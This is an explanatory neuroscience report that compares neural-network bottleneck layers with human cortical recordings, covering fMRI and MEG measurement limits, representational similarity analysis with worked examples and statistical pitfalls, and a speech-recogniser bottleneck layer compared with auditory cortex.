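# Comparing Neural-Network Bottleneck Layers with Human Cortex: Representational Similarity, Hyperalignment and the Limits of Shared Spaces

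## The two codes being compared

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it and passes the total through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer produces something useful, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Human cortex, the folded sheet of nerve tissue on the outside of the brain, also turns a photograph into activity spread over a very large number of elements. Over roughly the past decade, neuroscientists have presented the same pictures or sounds to networks and to people and compared the resulting activity, both to find working models of the brain and to learn what the networks represent.

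The comparison starts from tables of numbers. When a network processes an image, the outputs of all the units in one layer form the layer's activity pattern for that image. A layer of 1,000 units gives a list of 1,000 numbers. Stacking these lists for many images gives a stimulus-by-unit matrix, in which each row is the layer's response to one image and each column is one unit's response to every image.

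Brain data fit the same format, with places in the cortex replacing the units. Haxby and colleagues lay out fMRI data this way in *Hyperalignment*. The columns may be voxels (small boxes of scanned tissue) or vertices (points on a computer model of a person's cortical surface). For recordings made outside the head, they may be sources (estimates of the electrical activity at points inside it).

The Natural Scenes Dataset is a large public collection of brain scans. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that eight adults each viewed about 10,000 photographs, up to three times apiece, in a scanner with 1.8 mm voxels. All eight saw 872 of the photographs. The processed data give an estimated response strength per voxel for each viewing, and analysts average these over the repeats. For a region of 5,000 voxels, one person's data on the shared photographs form a table of 872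 rows and 5,000 columns, and a 1,000-unit layer shown the same photographs gives a table of 872 rows and 1,000 columns. The rows of the two tables correspond because each row is a photograph, but the columns do not.

### What the scanners measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve signals indirectly, by tracking oxygen in the blood. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, fresh blood brings in more oxygen than the tissue uses, and the surplus raises the fMRI signal, as Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer (2022) explain in *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* According to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, the signal peaks five to six seconds after the activity and fades over 12 to 15 seconds. The signal rises by perhaps 5% in primary visual cortex, the first cortical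 area to receive signals from the eyes, and by 0.5% to 1.5% in most other places.

The fMRI signal is also blurred. According to Himmelberg and colleagues, the signal from a point of activity in primary visual cortex spreads over a width of about 3.5 mm. In careful experiments, some fMRI methods can still resolve finer detail, such as the stripes of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, which are only about 1 mm wide.

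Each voxel pools many neurons, but the exact number is uncertain. *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2008) puts 5.5 million neurons in a typical voxel of 55 cubic millimetres, but it also gives an average density of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which implies 1.1 to 1.7 million. The larger figure seems to come from multiplying the voxel's volume by the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface, about 100,000. At the review's average density, a modern 1.8 mm voxel still holds about 117,000 to 175,000 neurons, which may not all respond to the same things.

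Logothetis describes recordings from monkeys in which the blood response stayed strong although the neurons had stopped firing, and concludes that the pooled fMRI signal follows the input to an area and its local processing more than its output. Himmelberg and colleagues, however, review experiments in which the fMRI signal in human visual cortex rose in proportion to the firing rates of monkey neurons as image contrast increased. The two findings are compatible because input and firing usually rise together, but a voxel's value does not directly measure firing rate.

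A successful analysis of voxel patterns does not prove that the result depended on fine detail. Researchers can use voxels in primary visual cortex to tell which way a striped pattern was tilted. The arrangement of neurons by preferred tilt repeats about every 2 mm there, so some took this result as evidence that fMRI patterns carry very fine information. Later work traced much of the effect to broad biases across the area, including those caused by changes in contrast at the edge of the picture.

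Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) track brain activity faster than fMRI does. EEG records voltages on the scalp, and MEG records the magnetic fields just outside it. Both mainly detect the currents that flow in pyramidal neurons, a common type of cortical cell, when these cells receive input. Hari and Parkkonen (2015), in *The brain timewise*, report that the two methods track activity on a scale of milliseconds, but that tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons must act together to produce a measurable signal, and experimenters often have to average many repeats to find it amid the noise.

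EEG and MEG are weak at locating the source of a signal, because many different arrangements of current inside the head would produce the same readings at the sensors. Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, call this problem underdetermined, since solving it requires added assumptions about anatomy or about which solutions are plausible. Under ideal conditions the errors are modest. *Revolutionizing Pediatric Neurophysiology With Magnetoencephalography* reports a test on an artificial head with 32 known current sources, in which MEG missed the true position by 3 mm on average and EEG by 7 to 8 mm.

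Locating the source of activity is harder in living brains. Afnan, Fratello and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG*, recorded MEG from nine epilepsy patients who also had electrodes inside their brains, which provided an approximate ground truth. The median error for epileptic discharges was 15 mm, with a spread of 12 mm. The error was 3.5 mm in a patient whose discharge arose near the surface and 28.3 mm in one whose discharge arose deep in the temporal lobe. Estimates for neighbouring points also leak into one another, so a map with thousands of points holds far fewer independent values. Once made, the estimates can be analysed much like fMRI data, as Raj, Verma and Nagarajan (2022) note in *Structure-function models of temporal, spatial, and spectral characteristics*. Unlike fMRI, MEG and EEG yield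 a new table every few milliseconds.

### Bottleneck layers

Researchers can compare any layer of a network with cortex in this way. This report mostly covers bottleneck layers, which have far fewer units than the layers before them. All the information must pass through them.

A designer may add a bottleneck layer to a classifier. Wingfield, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks for speech recognition*, studied a speech recogniser with a 26-unit layer between a 1,000-unit layer and a 6,027-unit output layer. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, and its bottleneck is a narrow middle layer that prevents it from simply copying that input. In recognition networks, such as those that match photographs of faces, the bottleneck is the final embedding, a vector of typically 128 to 512 numbers. Training pulls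 the vectors for the same person together and pushes those for different people apart, and the system then compares faces by the distance between their vectors.

The width of the layer puts a hard limit on what anyone can read out of it linearly. Call the number of units $k$, and let $H$ be the stimulus-by-unit matrix, with one row for each of $n$ stimuli and $k$ columns. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the $k$ units plus a constant. To predict $p$ voxels at once, choose $k$ weights for each voxel and collect them in a matrix $W$ with $k$ rows and $p$ columns. Leaving the constants aside, the predictions are

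$$\hat{Y} = HW.$$

Every column of $\hat{Y}$ is a weighted sum of the same $k$ columns of $H$, so the rank of $\hat{Y}$, the number of independent directions in which it varies, cannot exceed $k$, however large $p$ is. If each stimulus is a point in a space with one axis per voxel, all the predicted points lie in a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions.

For example, suppose the layer has two units and the region has three voxels, and the best weights make the first voxel follow the first unit and the second voxel follow the second unit. Whatever weights the third voxel gets, its predicted response is then a fixed weighted sum of the other two predictions. If the real third voxel varies independently of the other two, no choice of weights can reproduce that variation.

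The limit applies only to linear readouts. A later layer can compute $h^2$ from a single unit with output $h$, and $h^2$ is not a multiple of $h$. Nonlinear functions of $k$ numbers can fill many more than $k$ dimensions. The limit is also only an upper bound, because if several units rise and fall together, the layer uses fewer dimensions than it has units.

Engineers build bottlenecks for practical reasons. Connecting 1,000 units directly to 6,027 outputs takes about six million weights. Going through 26 units takes about 183,000, and Wingfield and colleagues report that this reduction lowers accuracy only slightly and helps keep the network from memorising its training data. Their scientific reason for using such a layer is that it is "both parsimonious and sufficient". If there is no route around the layer, whatever it drops cannot affect the output, so a network that still performs well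 must have kept what its task needs. The hope is that a layer with so few units will have kept little else. A small, relevant code would be a good candidate for what a brain area doing the same job might represent.

Good performance shows that the bottleneck layer holds enough information for the task, but not that it holds nothing more, because ordinary training does not penalise harmless extra information. If 20 units were enough to recognise speech sounds, a 26-unit layer would have room for the pitch of the speaker's voice as well. Which information is relevant also depends on the training target. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps to reconstruct its input, which for an image may include the lighting and background.

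Evidence from vision suggests that the choice of training target matters at least as much as its level of detail. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks of the same design on the same photographs, but sorted the photographs into 2 to 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. They compared the networks with human visual cortex using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares distances between activity patterns. With as few as eight classes, the networks' layers resembled high-level visual cortex at least as closely as those of the 1,000-class network. When the classes came from raw pixel statistics, the resemblance fell below that of an untrained network. The coarse and fine networks still scored differently when reduced to their leading dimensions, so coarse training had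 reorganised the code rather than just trimmed it.

Interpretability research tries to find out what goes on inside trained networks, often by labeling each unit according to the inputs that activate it. This works badly when a unit responds to a mixture of things. There is no strong reason to expect each bottleneck unit to respond to only one thing, because one could replace the $k$ units with $k$ linearly independent mixtures of them, adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, and get exactly the same output.

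Comparing a layer with the brain avoids labelling. Researchers test whether the layer as a whole arranges stimuli as some cortical area does, and draw on what neuroscientists already know about that area. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) presents this kind of comparison as a way to gain mechanistic understanding that behaviour alone cannot provide. *Neural Functional Alignment Space* (2026) proposes describing whole networks, whatever their design or input, by their profiles of similarity to the brain.

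The borrowed knowledge is uncertain, since much of it comes from the same blurred signals. The match can also be lopsided. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* cites a finding that layers predict neural responses much better than neural responses predict layers, so a layer may predict a brain area's responses well and still contain much that has no counterpart there.

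### Three obstacles

The columns of the bottleneck's table can't be matched with those of the table for a patch of cortex, because no unit corresponds to a particular voxel and the tables have different numbers of columns. Mehta and Bonner give this as their reason for using RSA, which discards the columns and keeps only the distances between rows. The main alternative is to fit a linear map from the units to the voxels, as in the equation above. The two methods measure slightly different things, and the same layer can do well on one and poorly on the other.

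Cortex also differs from person to person. The traditional way to correct for this is anatomical alignment, which matches brains by the shape and folding of the cortex. Software models each person's cortex as a surface and warps it onto a standard one, so that a given vertex marks the same anatomical location in everyone. This lines up large areas fairly well, but the fine patterns within them still differ between people.

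Haxby and colleagues describe a test in which a computer tries to identify which short segment of a film a person was watching, using only other people's responses to the film. It succeeded 1.0% of the time after anatomical alignment and 13.7% of the time after hyperalignment, which rotates each person's activity patterns into a common space. Guessing succeeds less than 0.1% of the time in tests of this kind. Anatomical alignment therefore misses much of the information that people's responses share, because that information is arranged differently in each brain. A researcher who averages people vertex by vertex before comparing them with a network will lose that information, and may then wrongly attribute the poor match to the network.

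The remaining difficulty is noise, which affects only the table of brain responses. A typical trained network gives the same numbers each time it is shown the same photograph, but a person's voxels give different numbers because the signal is weak and because attention, alertness and the scanner itself drift. Averaging repeated viewings helps, but scanner time is expensive, and even the Natural Scenes Dataset shows each image at most three times. Many analysts therefore also discard the least reliable measurements, as Mehta and Bonner do with voxels and electrodes that fall below a set threshold. Some noise remains after both steps, so even a layer that reproduced a region's code exactly would not get a perfect score.

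## Representational similarity analysis, step by step

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares only the distances between stimuli, so it doesn't require matching units with voxels. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings, computational models and behaviour. They demonstrated it on fMRI responses to pictures of objects, measured in early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. They compared both regions with models ranging from very simple to fairly complex.

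### From stimuli to distances

The experimenter chooses a set of $n$ stimuli and records the activity pattern that each one produces in the brain region and in the layer. For each system, the experimenter then computes the distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli and enters it in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with one row and one column per stimulus. The diagonal holds zeros and the lower half mirrors the upper half, so the analysis needs only the $n(n-1)/2$ values above the diagonal.

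The size of an RDM depends on the number of stimuli, not the number of units or voxels. Given the same stimuli, a 26-unit layer and a 5,000-voxel region yield RDMs of the same size, so the analyst can correlate their upper triangles directly.

A 2025 paper, *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, still used this basic recipe, applying it to 50 natural images, 40 artificial shapes and 10 letters, which give 1,225, 780 and 45 distances respectively. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, also build RDMs without a network, from people's judgements of similarity, from how often people confuse two objects, and from hypotheses, such as that a brain region represents all animals alike.

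### Choosing a distance

Let $x$ and $y$ be the patterns for two stimuli, written as rows of $p$ numbers, one per voxel or unit. Four distance measures are common:

| Measure | Formula | What it disregards |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $\lVert x-y\rVert$ | Any shift that all patterns share |
| Cosine | $1-\dfrac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$ | The strength of each pattern |
| Correlation | $1-r$, with Pearson's $r$ taken across voxels | The strength and the mean of each pattern |
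| Cross-validated Mahalanobis | $(x_A-y_A)\,\Sigma^{-1}(x_B-y_B)^{T}$ | Noise that is independent between data sets $A$ and $B$ |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two response patterns. If one picture evokes twice the response of another in every voxel, their patterns are far apart by this measure, but their cosine distance is zero. Correlation distance is the cosine distance after subtracting each pattern's mean across voxels.

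One argument for subtracting the mean in fMRI is that each voxel pools many neurons and so exaggerates whatever the whole population does together. Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, built this pooling into their models by moving each simulated unit's response part of the way towards the population average. Their best models needed that step to fit the data. But correlation distance can make two stimuli look far apart even when a region does not distinguish them. If the region barely responds to either stimulus, the measured patterns are mostly noise, so $r$ is close to 0 and the distance is close to 1.

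The Mahalanobis distance uses $\Sigma$, the covariance of the noise across voxels, to give less weight to differences in noisy directions. If the noise in two voxels tends to rise and fall together from trial to trial, a difference between stimuli along that shared direction is hard to tell from noise, so it counts for less.

Noise also inflates distances. Suppose the measured pattern for stimulus $i$ is $\hat{x}_i = x_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma_i^2$ in each voxel, and let $c_{ij}$ be the covariance between the errors for stimuli $i$ and $j$. The expected squared Euclidean distance is then

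$$E\,\lVert \hat{x}_i-\hat{x}_j\rVert^2 = \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 + p\,(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2c_{ij}).$$

Errors in single voxels can be positive or negative, but their squares are never negative, so they add up across voxels. With 100 voxels, a noise variance of 1 and independent errors, two stimuli with identical true patterns have an average squared distance of 200. If the errors are independent and equally large for all stimuli, every squared distance grows by the same expected amount, so the expected distances keep their true rank order. If some stimuli have noisier estimates, or if the errors for some pairs are correlated, the order can change.

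Cross-validation removes the inflation. The analyst estimates the difference between two patterns twice, from separate data sets $A$ and $B$ (usually from different scanner runs), and multiplies the two estimates. The errors in $A$ and $B$ are independent, so their products average to zero, which leaves the true squared distance on average. The method requires repeats of every stimulus, and some estimates come out negative. Analysts have to keep the negative values, since replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

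A cross-validated distance also has a meaningful zero. Carlin and Kriegeskorte used this property in a study that scanned ten people as they viewed 12 computer-generated faces, each in two views, over 2,496 trials across four days. The faces varied in their distance and direction from an average face. In the fusiform face area, distances between responses to faces that differed only in direction were reliably above zero for ordinary and caricatured faces, and less consistently so for faces close to the average. The same test would have been meaningless with uncorrected distances, because noise alone would have made every distance positive.

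### A worked example with four stimuli

Suppose a network layer and a brain region give the following distances between four stimuli. Rank 1 is the smallest distance.

| Pair | Network distance | Brain distance | Network rank | Brain rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4 | 5 |
| 1–4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| 2–3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3 | 3 |
| 2–4 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 5 | 6 |
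| 3–4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |

Nili and colleagues recommend comparing RDMs by rank, because fMRI may stretch or compress neural distances in ways that no model predicts. The usual choice is Spearman's rho. The differences in rank are −1, −1, 2, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. With six distances,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 8}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 1-\frac{48}{210} = 0.77.$$

The match looks good mostly because, in both systems, stimuli 1 and 2 are close together, stimuli 3 and 4 are close together, and all other pairs are far apart. Stimuli 1 and 2 might be two faces, and 3 and 4 two houses.

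To see how much this split contributes, suppose that the two systems shared only the split, and that the order inside each group of distances was random. The two within-group pairs would have an average rank of 1.5, and the four between-group pairs an average rank of 4.5, which are 2 below and 1 above the overall mean of 3.5. Summing the products of the two systems' deviations over all six pairs gives $2\times 4 + 4\times 1 = 12$. Dividing by 17.5, the sum of squared deviations for six ranks, gives an expected rho of 0.69.

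So the split alone accounts for 0.69 of the 0.77. If the systems shared the split but ranked everything else in opposite orders, rho would still be 0.37. The evidence for a finer match is weak, since rho is 0.4 among the four between-group distances and the systems rank the two within-group distances in opposite orders.

Spearman's rho can also favor a model that predicts less. A model that contains only the split, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between groups, has a rho of 0.83 with the brain. This is higher than the network's rho, although the model predicts nothing about the finer order. It happens because rho is computed on ranks, and tied ranks have less spread, so the formula divides by a smaller number.

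Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a when some models predict ties. Tau-a is the number of pairs of distances that are in the same order in both RDMs, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The six distances make 15 pairs. For the network, 12 pairs are in the same order as in the brain and 3 are in the opposite order, so tau-a is 0.60. For the split-only model, 8 are in the same order and 7 are tied, so tau-a is 0.53, and the network now scores higher. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues where the correct model was known, two category models scored significantly higher than the correct model under Spearman's rho, but the correct model ranked first under tau-a.

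One of the best-known uses of the method is *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), which compared the two species' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. Four people in an fMRI scanner and two monkeys with electrodes in their brains saw the same 92 object pictures. The human RDM came from 316 voxels and the monkey RDM from 674 single neurons, and the two correlated at 0.49 (Pearson's $r$).

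Both RDMs showed a strong split between animate and inanimate objects, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues recomputed the correlation separately for each kind of pair. It was 0.51 for pairs of animate objects, 0.20 for pairs of inanimate objects and 0.19 for mixed pairs. The match therefore went beyond the animate–inanimate split. But the animate objects also split coarsely into faces and bodies, which must account for some of the 0.51. The correlation was 0.31 among all faces, human and animal, and −0.05 among human faces alone. That last figure rests on 12 pictures and 66 distances, so the test had little power, but it gives no evidence that the match extends to distinguishing individual human faces.

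### Testing for chance

The entries of an RDM are not independent. Stimulus 1 appears in three of the six distances in the example, so a poor measurement of it distorts all three, and the usual p-value for a correlation does not apply. The analyst instead shuffles the stimulus labels by reordering the rows and columns of one RDM together, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as high as the true labelling does.

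Four stimuli have only 24 possible labellings, and four of these, including the true one, give a rho of 0.77 or more. The p-value is therefore 4/24, or 0.17, so the match in the example could easily be chance. Even a perfect match could not give a p-value below 1/24, or 0.04. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven stimuli, since six allow only 720 labellings, and their software requires at least 20. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 92 stimuli and drew 10,000 random relabellings, none of which reached the observed correlation of 0.49.

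Label shuffling tests only whether the two RDMs are related for the people and stimuli in the experiment. To generalise to other people, the analyst computes one score per person and tests whether the scores are reliably above zero. Nili and colleagues make this the default when there are 12 or more people. To generalise to other stimuli, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of stimuli at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time. The spread of these scores estimates how much the score would vary in a repeat of the experiment with different stimuli.

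The bootstrap can also test which of two models is closer to the brain. Label shuffling cannot, because it simulates a world in which neither model is related to the brain, and usually both are. Nili and colleagues warn that the basic bootstrap is slightly optimistic. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt and colleagues developed a version that generalises to new people and new stimuli at once and also works for models with fitted parameters. Simply resampling people and stimuli together overstates the uncertainty, because it counts the measurement noise about three times, so the method needs a correction.

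### What RSA ignores

With Euclidean distances and a rank or Pearson comparison, RSA ignores any rotation or reflection of the axes and any change of overall scale. To prove it, replace every pattern $x_i$ by $y_i = a\,x_iQ + t$, where $a$ is a positive number, $Q$ is a rotation or reflection (so that $QQ^{T}=I$) and $t$ is a shift common to all patterns. Then

$$\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2 = a^2\,(x_i-x_j)\,QQ^{T}(x_i-x_j)^{T} = a^2\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2,$$

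so every distance is multiplied by the same $a$, which changes neither the ranks nor Pearson's $r$.

A brain region whose code is a rotation of a layer's code, with each unit's signal spread over many voxels, gets a perfect RSA score. The drawback is that RSA cannot distinguish a code in which one unit responds only to faces from one that spreads the same information over a hundred units.

Stretching a representation along one axis can change its RSA score. Doubling the output of one unit in a bottleneck layer and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behavior exactly the same, but distances along that unit's axis double and the RDM changes. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different RSA scores. Linear prediction, which fits a weight for each unit, is much less sensitive to this rescaling.

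Correlation distance can also change under rotation. For example, across two voxels, the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2) have $r=-1$ because the first falls from one voxel to the next and the second rises. Their correlation distance is therefore 2, the largest possible. A quarter turn clockwise makes them (1, −2) and (2, −1). Both patterns now fall, so $r=1$ and the correlation distance is 0. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{2}$ before and after the rotation.

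Rotation can change correlation distance because subtracting a pattern's mean removes one direction, the one in which all voxels rise together, and a rotation can move the difference between two stimuli into that direction. Rotations that leave this direction fixed, such as swapping voxels, don't change the distance. Cosine distance doesn't subtract the mean and is unchanged by any rotation, but it measures angles from the origin, so it changes if the same shift is added to all patterns. For a bottleneck layer, the mean across units usually has no meaning, so Euclidean or cosine distance seems the safer choice.

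### Searching across cortex and time

A searchlight analysis covers the whole brain instead of one region chosen in advance. For each voxel, the analyst builds an RDM from the small patch of cortex centred there, compares it with the network layer's RDM, and records the score at that voxel. The resulting map shows where the local geometry resembles the layer's. Because this involves so many tests, the analyst must also control the number of false positives. Nili and colleagues tried this on 20 simulated people with a known signal in one region, using spheres with a radius of 7 mm, and held the expected share of false positives among the voxels marked as significant to 5%.

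With MEG or EEG, the analyst can also build one RDM per moment and see when the brain's geometry comes to resemble a given layer's. *MNE-RSA* (van Vliet, 2025) describes software that makes such comparisons across both space and time. One example compares the geometry of embedding vectors from FaceNet, a face-recognition network, with that of estimated brain activity during the first half-second after each picture appears. Each comparison uses activity within 2 cm of a point on the cortex and within 50 milliseconds of a given moment.

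The proof that rotation leaves an RDM unchanged applies to a searchlight only if the rotation stays within its patch. If two people's patterns across a large region differ only by a rotation, their RDMs for the whole region will agree. But the rotation may have moved information from one patch to another, so their searchlight maps may not agree anywhere.

Many studies use fixed parcels from a standard atlas instead. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, divided each hemisphere into 180 parcels and compared brain responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset with every layer of 37 pretrained vision and language networks. For vision networks, early visual cortex best matched the shallow layers, and a region on the side of the brain that responds to motion and bodies best matched the deepest layers.

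The parcels that matched vision networks well were almost exactly those whose RDMs matched across people, and a simple curve relating the two scores explained 94% of the variance. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla take this as a sign that both scores reflect the same stimulus-driven signal. But signal quality also varies across the cortex, and RDMs matched best across people in the parcels with the most reliable data. A map of raw scores therefore partly shows where the scanner works well, so researchers compare scores with a noise ceiling, the highest score possible given the noise in the data.

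### Letting the features stretch

Because RSA is sensitive to stretching, a network may have all the right features and still score badly by giving them the wrong emphasis. Reweighted RSA lets the data set the emphasis. If $h_{ik}$ is the output of unit $k$ for stimulus $i$, the model's squared distances become

$$d_{ij}^2=\sum_k w_k^2\,(h_{ik}-h_{jk})^2,$$

which is a weighted sum of one RDM per unit. The weights on these RDMs cannot be negative, since no amount of emphasis on a feature can bring together two stimuli that differ in it.

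Carlin and Kriegeskorte used this approach for a model built from Gabor filters, which detect stripes of a particular width and tilt at a particular place in the image, and fitted one weight for each of five stripe widths. In the fusiform face area, this model did about as well as their best theory of how the brain represents faces, which assumed units that respond more strongly the further a face is from the average in a preferred direction. The Gabor model contains nothing specific to faces, so this result makes it harder to draw conclusions about faces from that region's RDM.

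Reweighting makes RSA less simple. The analyst has to fit the weights on some stimuli and score the model on others, or the extra freedom will inflate the score. With 26 or more weights, this takes many stimuli. The result also depends on the choice of axes, because stretching individual units is not the same as stretching rotated mixtures of them.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, go in the opposite direction and discard part of the geometry. Their topological RSA passes each distance $d$ through a function with a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$:

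$$GT_{l,u}(d)=\begin{cases}0 & d\le l\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & l<d<u\\[6pt] 1 & d\ge u\end{cases}$$

Distances below $l$ count as zero, because noise makes small differences unreliable. Distances above $u$ all count as the same, for two reasons. Once two stimuli can be distinguished perfectly from a brain area's activity, moving them further apart adds nothing. The exact distance is also likely to vary from person to person, because there are so many directions in which two stimuli can be far apart. Setting $l=0$ and $u$ to the largest distance gives back an ordinary RDM, up to scale. When the two thresholds are close together, the matrix shows little more than which stimuli are neighbours.

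In the four-stimulus example, setting $l=0.3$ and $u=0.7$ makes the two RDMs identical, with 0 for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 and 1 for the rest, so their correlation rises from 0.77 to 1. This is an improvement if the finer differences were noise, but not if they reflected a real disagreement, and we can't tell which from the transform alone.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested this by trying to identify a network layer from copies of the network trained with different random starting weights, and a visual area from other people's scans. Topological RSA matched ordinary RSA at both tasks. Much of what identifies a layer or an area therefore seems to survive the loss of detail, but the evidence does not show that topological RSA is better at telling models apart.

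### Bias from the task and the noise

These steps assume that the brain's RDM reflects neural activity. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) found a case where it mostly reflected the schedule of the experiment. People performed a task with 16 conditions, some of which tended to follow certain others. An RSA of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes involved in decisions, sorted the conditions into three clear groups that matched the structure of the task. Cai and colleagues then ran the same analysis on random numbers. The result looked almost the same and explained 84% of the variance (standard deviation 12%) in the off-diagonal values from the real data.

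The cause lies in how analysts estimate activity patterns. The blood response is slow, so responses to nearby events overlap. The standard method describes the recorded signal $Y$ as $X\beta+\varepsilon$, where $X$ holds the expected time course of each condition, $\beta$ the true patterns and $\varepsilon$ the noise, and then solves for the patterns by least squares. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\beta+(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}\varepsilon.$$

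The second term is noise that has passed through the schedule. If the true patterns have covariance $U$ across conditions, and the noise has covariance $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ over time, the estimated patterns have covariance $U+B$, where

$$B=(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}\Sigma_\varepsilon X(X^{T}X)^{-1}.$$

The squared distance between conditions $i$ and $j$ then grows by $p\,(B_{ii}+B_{jj}-2B_{ij})$. This is the earlier noise formula, but which pairs share their errors now depends on the schedule. When two conditions overlap in time, the method must divide one signal between them, so an overestimate for one tends to come with an underestimate for the other. The distortion differs from pair to pair and changes the rank order, which no choice of rank correlation can undo.

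Some researchers skip the least-squares step and take the raw signal six seconds after each event. This does not avoid bias, because fMRI noise drifts slowly and makes patterns recorded close together in time look alike. Cai and colleagues analyzed scans of resting people as if they had been doing the 16-condition task. The raw patterns still produced similarity structure, and the predicted bias explained 51% of its variance.

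The size of the bias depends on the order of the stimuli. If each person sees them in a different random order, the bias differs from person to person and largely averages out. It is worst when everyone sees the same order and that order follows the categories of interest. A network's RDM doesn't depend on presentation order, so the bias will usually lower the network's score. But if an experiment shows all its faces and then all its houses, drift alone can make the responses within each category look alike, and any network that separates faces from houses will appear to match the brain.

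Comparing patterns only across separate runs removes most of the bias, since errors in one run are independent of those in another. This works well for the cross-validated distances described earlier but less well for correlations, because noise still inflates the standard deviations in the denominator and makes all the patterns look less similar than they are. When the signal is weak, a condition's pattern can look more like another condition's pattern than like its own pattern from another run.

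For experiments that have to compare conditions within a single run, Cai and colleagues propose Bayesian RSA. It averages over all the values the patterns might have, rather than relying on a single estimate, and finds the covariance $U$ that makes the raw recording most likely. They tested it by adding an artificial signal with a known structure to about 4% of the voxels in resting scans. The method recovered the structure with much less bias than ordinary RSA, although some bias remained when the signal was very weak.

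## A 26-unit speech-recognition layer compared with auditory cortex

Wingfield and colleagues ran probably the most direct test of a bottleneck layer against human cortex. They examined how the 26-unit layer of a speech recogniser arranges speech sounds. They then searched listeners' auditory cortex for regions that arrange spoken words as the network's layers do, and used the brain results to redesign the network.

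### The recogniser

The network labels short slices of sound. Its input represents 125 ms of audio as 720 numbers, which give the energy in 40 frequency bands, and how fast that energy is changing, for each of nine overlapping frames. Five layers of 1,000 units follow, then the 26-unit bottleneck and the 6,027 outputs. One output stands for non-speech, and each of the others stands for part of a speech sound between particular neighbours, such as the start of the vowel in "cat". A hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, then combines the outputs over time into words. Counting the input as layer 1, the 1,000-unit layers are layers 2 to 6 and the bottleneck is layer 7.

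Wingfield and colleagues trained the network on 200 hours of British English from BBC television. They then used 976 single words, none of them among the 400 test words, to adapt it to the voice in their brain experiment.

A version of the network was a key part of the winning entry in a 2015 contest for transcribing broadcasts, but it uses no information from outside its 125 ms window. Whisper, a recogniser used in many later brain studies, takes in 30 seconds of sound at once, according to *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*.

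### How the 26 units arrange speech sounds

Wingfield and colleagues averaged each layer's activity over the duration of each speech sound in the 400 words. They labelled each pattern by the sound itself and by how a speaker makes it. Consonants have a place of articulation (the lips for "b", the tip of the tongue for "d") and a manner (air is blocked completely for "b", pushed through a narrow gap for "s" and sent through the nose for "m"). Vowels differ in how far forward (frontness) and how high (closeness) the tongue sits.

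The Davies–Bouldin index measures how well a set of labels picks out separate clusters. Let $S_i$ be the average distance of the patterns with label $i$ from their centre, and let $M_{ij}$ be the distance between the centres for labels $i$ and $j$. With $K$ labels, the index is

$$DB=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}}.$$

For each label, the formula takes the other label that is hardest to separate from it, then averages these worst cases. Lower values mean better separation. Suppose that stops, nasals and fricatives each have a spread of 1, and that the distance between centres is 4 for stops and nasals, 5 for nasals and fricatives, and 8 for stops and fricatives. The worst ratios of summed spread to distance are 2/4 for stops, 2/4 for nasals and 2/5 for fricatives, so the index is their average, 0.47. Halving the spread of every cluster would halve the index.

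The bottleneck had the best clustering index of any layer for place, manner and the identity of the sound, and the second best for frontness. For closeness it did better than layer 6 but was not the best. Clustering generally improved with depth. Every layer did better than all 5,000 random relabellings in a permutation test, so the test does not distinguish the bottleneck from the other layers, and the evidence for it is that it ranked first or second on most of the labellings.

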